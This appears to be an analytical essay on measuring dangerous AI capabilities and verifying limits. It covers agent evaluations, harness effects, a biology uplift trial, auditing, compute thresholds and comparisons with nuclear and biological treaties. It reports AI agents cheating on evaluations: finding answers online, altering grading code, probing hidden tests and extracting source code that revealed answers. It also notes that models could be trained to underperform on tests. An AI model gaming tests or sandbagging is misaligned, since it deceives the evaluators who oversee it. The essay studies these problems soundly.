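*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples of scores that were too high or too low. Some agents found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs, and others altered the program that was marking them. A scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16 per cent worse than it was. In a test of airline customer service, errors and ambiguities in the tasks hid nearly half of what the best agents could reliably do.

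Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to count passes and failures and also read the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Logs can show that a model cheated or that a broken tool held it back, but evaluators still have to decide how to count the attempts in which it cheated.

### Three time horizons for one model

This problem spoiled METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

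Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. It sometimes submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another task, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table compares each result with a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours.

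| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The first interval just reaches the threshold, while the second extends far below and far above it. Both higher estimates are also for tasks much longer than the ones METR used.

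METR's usual method makes sense for testing whether a model can do long software projects properly, since a developer who steals the answers has not done the project. But it can make a model look less capable the more it cheats, because some of those attempts might have succeeded without cheating. The method also depends on METR catching the cheating. If the threshold were about hacking, the cheating would be evidence of danger, because Sol was finding and exploiting flaws in the test environment.

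Whoever writes a threshold could specify in advance that cheating counts as failure. Everyone would then get 11.3 hours from these data, but they would still disagree about what Sol could do. METR concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That may well have been right, but METR based it on expert judgement, the long-term trend in AI, and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, rather than on the measurement it had set out to make.

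### The software around the model

A score can change just as much when nobody cheats, because it can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions, and it doesn't test a dangerous ability. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

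The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions to fit in its memory. The two headline scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but this explains very little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

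OpenAI had found the same effect in July. Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent after OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its products, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had a good reason to investigate, because a low score on an intelligence test is embarrassing. A company may be less curious about a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because that score spares it from adding safeguards.

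A change of harness can also make progress look faster than it was. News reports compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made the same comparison, but then pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard harness allows fair comparisons between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A safety threshold should normally use something closer to the second, because an attacker will use whatever software works best. An unchanged model can then cross the threshold after its release because somebody has written better software for it. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", in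 a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Companies' biological thresholds depend on how much a model helps people, so the most direct test is to give some people a model and see whether they do better than people without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that resemble the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

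Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, so this result looks like good evidence that such tests exaggerate the danger.

But the trial was too small to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard formula, the trial would have needed roughly 250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

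Other results suggested that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

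Nobody can say whether these models gave "meaningful" help in the sense of OpenAI's High threshold, because the framework doesn't specify whether a 1.4-fold improvement would count. A numerical threshold, such as doubling a novice's chance of success, would not have settled the matter either, because the plausible range for the improvement includes values above and below a doubling.

The trial could also misrepresent the risk from real attackers. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one process, all of which would make an attack harder. But they were not especially good at using AI. Two in five never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have learned more from the same models.

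A trial like this also takes a long time. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that September. A company that waited for laboratory evidence on each model would often get it after the model had a successor. Written tests are much faster, but the trial gives some reason to doubt that they predict what novices can do.

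### From ability to risk

Even a reliable measurement of a model's ability doesn't show how much harm would follow. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many cyber thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. It proposes using a Bayesian network, which breaks the path to harm into linked events and estimates how likely each one is given the others. For phishing, the events might be a model writing a convincing email, the email getting past a filter and the recipient clicking the link. A new test result would change the estimate for the first event, and a better filter would change the estimate for the second.

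This would make it easier to see which assumption people disagree about. But experts have to estimate many of the probabilities, and they find this hard to do well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on the best way to model these risks. The EU's Code of Practice nevertheless tells companies to use "state of the art" methods, without specifying what those are.

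### Letting an auditor in

Outsiders could trust a company's findings more if an independent auditor checked them. METR's review of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the most thorough public example. It took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR could interview staff and see test scores for unreleased models.

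The choice of measure mattered here too. In informal polls, enthusiastic users of Anthropic's best internal model among its staff reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, although progress had only about doubled. Such polls are weak evidence, but a threshold based on them would have led to a very different conclusion.

The auditor METR, which had access to private documents, thought Anthropic was closer to its threshold than a reader of the public risk report would have. In that report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's indicators.

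The public still had to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepting that the redactions made the work harder to check but saying that publishing the details might show other companies how to go faster. His reason is serious, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. METR did win the right to say when a redaction affected its findings.

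METR had less independence when it tested Sol. It needed OpenAI's approval for the text, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches current best practice. At the second, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not feasible yet. An audit can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring between detailed reviews.

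A government may not trust an auditor based in a rival's country, however good the auditor's access is. If China's leaders wanted to know whether an American company had crossed an agreed threshold, they would probably want evidence that their own experts could check.

### Counting computing power

Many proposals for agreements between states limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, because compute is much easier to check than what a model can do. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. An inspector can count the chips and measure how much electricity they use, although this is less direct than weighing uranium.

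Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban groups of more than 16 leading chips outside monitored buildings.

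If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would reach the upper limit in about 29 days, while 16 chips would need about five years. The lower limit would be easier to break in secret, since 16 chips could reach it in about 18 days.

Compute is a poor guide to danger, however, because training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model trained at the legal limit in two years would match one that would need nine times that limit today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods. Inspectors would find this research harder to detect than a large training run because it needs far less equipment. Training compute also doesn't measure improvements made after training. Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, for example, came from the same trained model.

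Compute is more useful for deciding which models need testing than which are dangerous. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies to models above 10²⁶. A developer whose model exceeds either threshold takes on extra duties but does not have to stop.

States could try to verify more than compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been through formal peer review, divide the job into two parts. Inspectors would check that a state's declared use of chips was what it claimed, including the results of any required tests, and that it had no undeclared data centres. Six kinds of evidence could help:

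- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, because they don't require new technology. How well they would work depends on how loyal the staff are and how well those staff can lie. A determined state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them. Baker and colleagues also distinguish between whether a rule is followed and whether it reduces the danger. An inspector might prove that a model scored below the agreed limit on an agreed test, even though the model would have exceeded it with a better harness.

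### Two written bans that are hard to check

Governments have signed bans before without being able to detect every violation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define an explosion. During the negotiations, nuclear powers suggested allowing small tests, with limits ranging from the equivalent of a few pounds of TNT to hundreds of tons. They settled on allowing none, a standard known as zero yield, although the treaty doesn't use that phrase.

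Zero is the sort of natural break that Schelling thought suited a limit, but a zero limit on nuclear testing can be hard to verify. Weapons laboratories use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States considers these experiments legal and any that do start such a reaction illegal, but the two can be almost impossible to tell apart from outside.

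The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring network operates anyway, with more than 300 stations and laboratories that monitor for shock waves, underwater and very low-frequency sound, and radioactive particles. The network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton. It cannot reliably detect a test equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT in a sealed chamber. In 2019 an American intelligence chief said that Russia had probably broken the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. Inspectors could not visit the site, because the treaty allows such visits only once it is in force.

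Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, the problem is more basic because outsiders have to judge what a laboratory's work is for. The treaty bans biological agents in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without any germs in it, to study how to defend against one. Even American officials disagreed about whether this was legal.

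The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could raise the same objection to inspections of their data centres.

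Both texts leave important terms open, yet the test ban has done much better. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a full nuclear test since 1998. This is partly because the older nuclear powers already had data from hundreds of tests and could study their weapons with computers, but detection probably helped as well. A government that wants to prove a powerful new design usually needs an explosion large enough for other countries to notice, and tests that escape notice tend to be less useful. The Soviet biological programme had no comparable stage that would have exposed it.

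A limit can still work when there is some doubt about small violations, if large ones are obvious. With AI, the size of a data centre is obvious, but a dangerous ability may appear without any visible change. Intent is also as hard to judge as it is in biology, because a model that finds flaws for a software company to fix can find them for an attacker.

### What this does to written and unwritten limits

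Tests for dangerous capabilities are often too imprecise for an exact written threshold. To address this, a threshold can specify the test itself, including the harness, the number of attempts and how cheating is handled. Two laboratories should then get similar results, but the threshold would need rewriting whenever the test became obsolete, and developers could train their models to do badly on the test.

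Another option is to make the rule depend on the uncertainty, for example by requiring a developer to act unless the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold. With a threshold of 40 hours, Sol would have been borderline even on METR's lowest estimate. This rule would give companies a reason to pay for better tests, since an imprecise result would count against them. But if tests keep getting less precise, the rule would eventually apply to nearly every new model, and companies would press for a looser one.

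Vague wording avoids these technical problems, but it makes violations harder to recognise, and rival states have no independent judge to interpret it. An unwritten understanding is even harder for an inspector to check, unless it concerns acts that outsiders can see, as the American understanding with Israel did. METR could compare Anthropic's evidence with the company's published wording and argue about the result, but an inspector sent to check the Shenzhen understanding would have no definition of a major military operation or of human involvement, and no agreed list of places to visit. China and the United States would have to negotiate the definitions and the list first, which would mean writing down much of the agreement.
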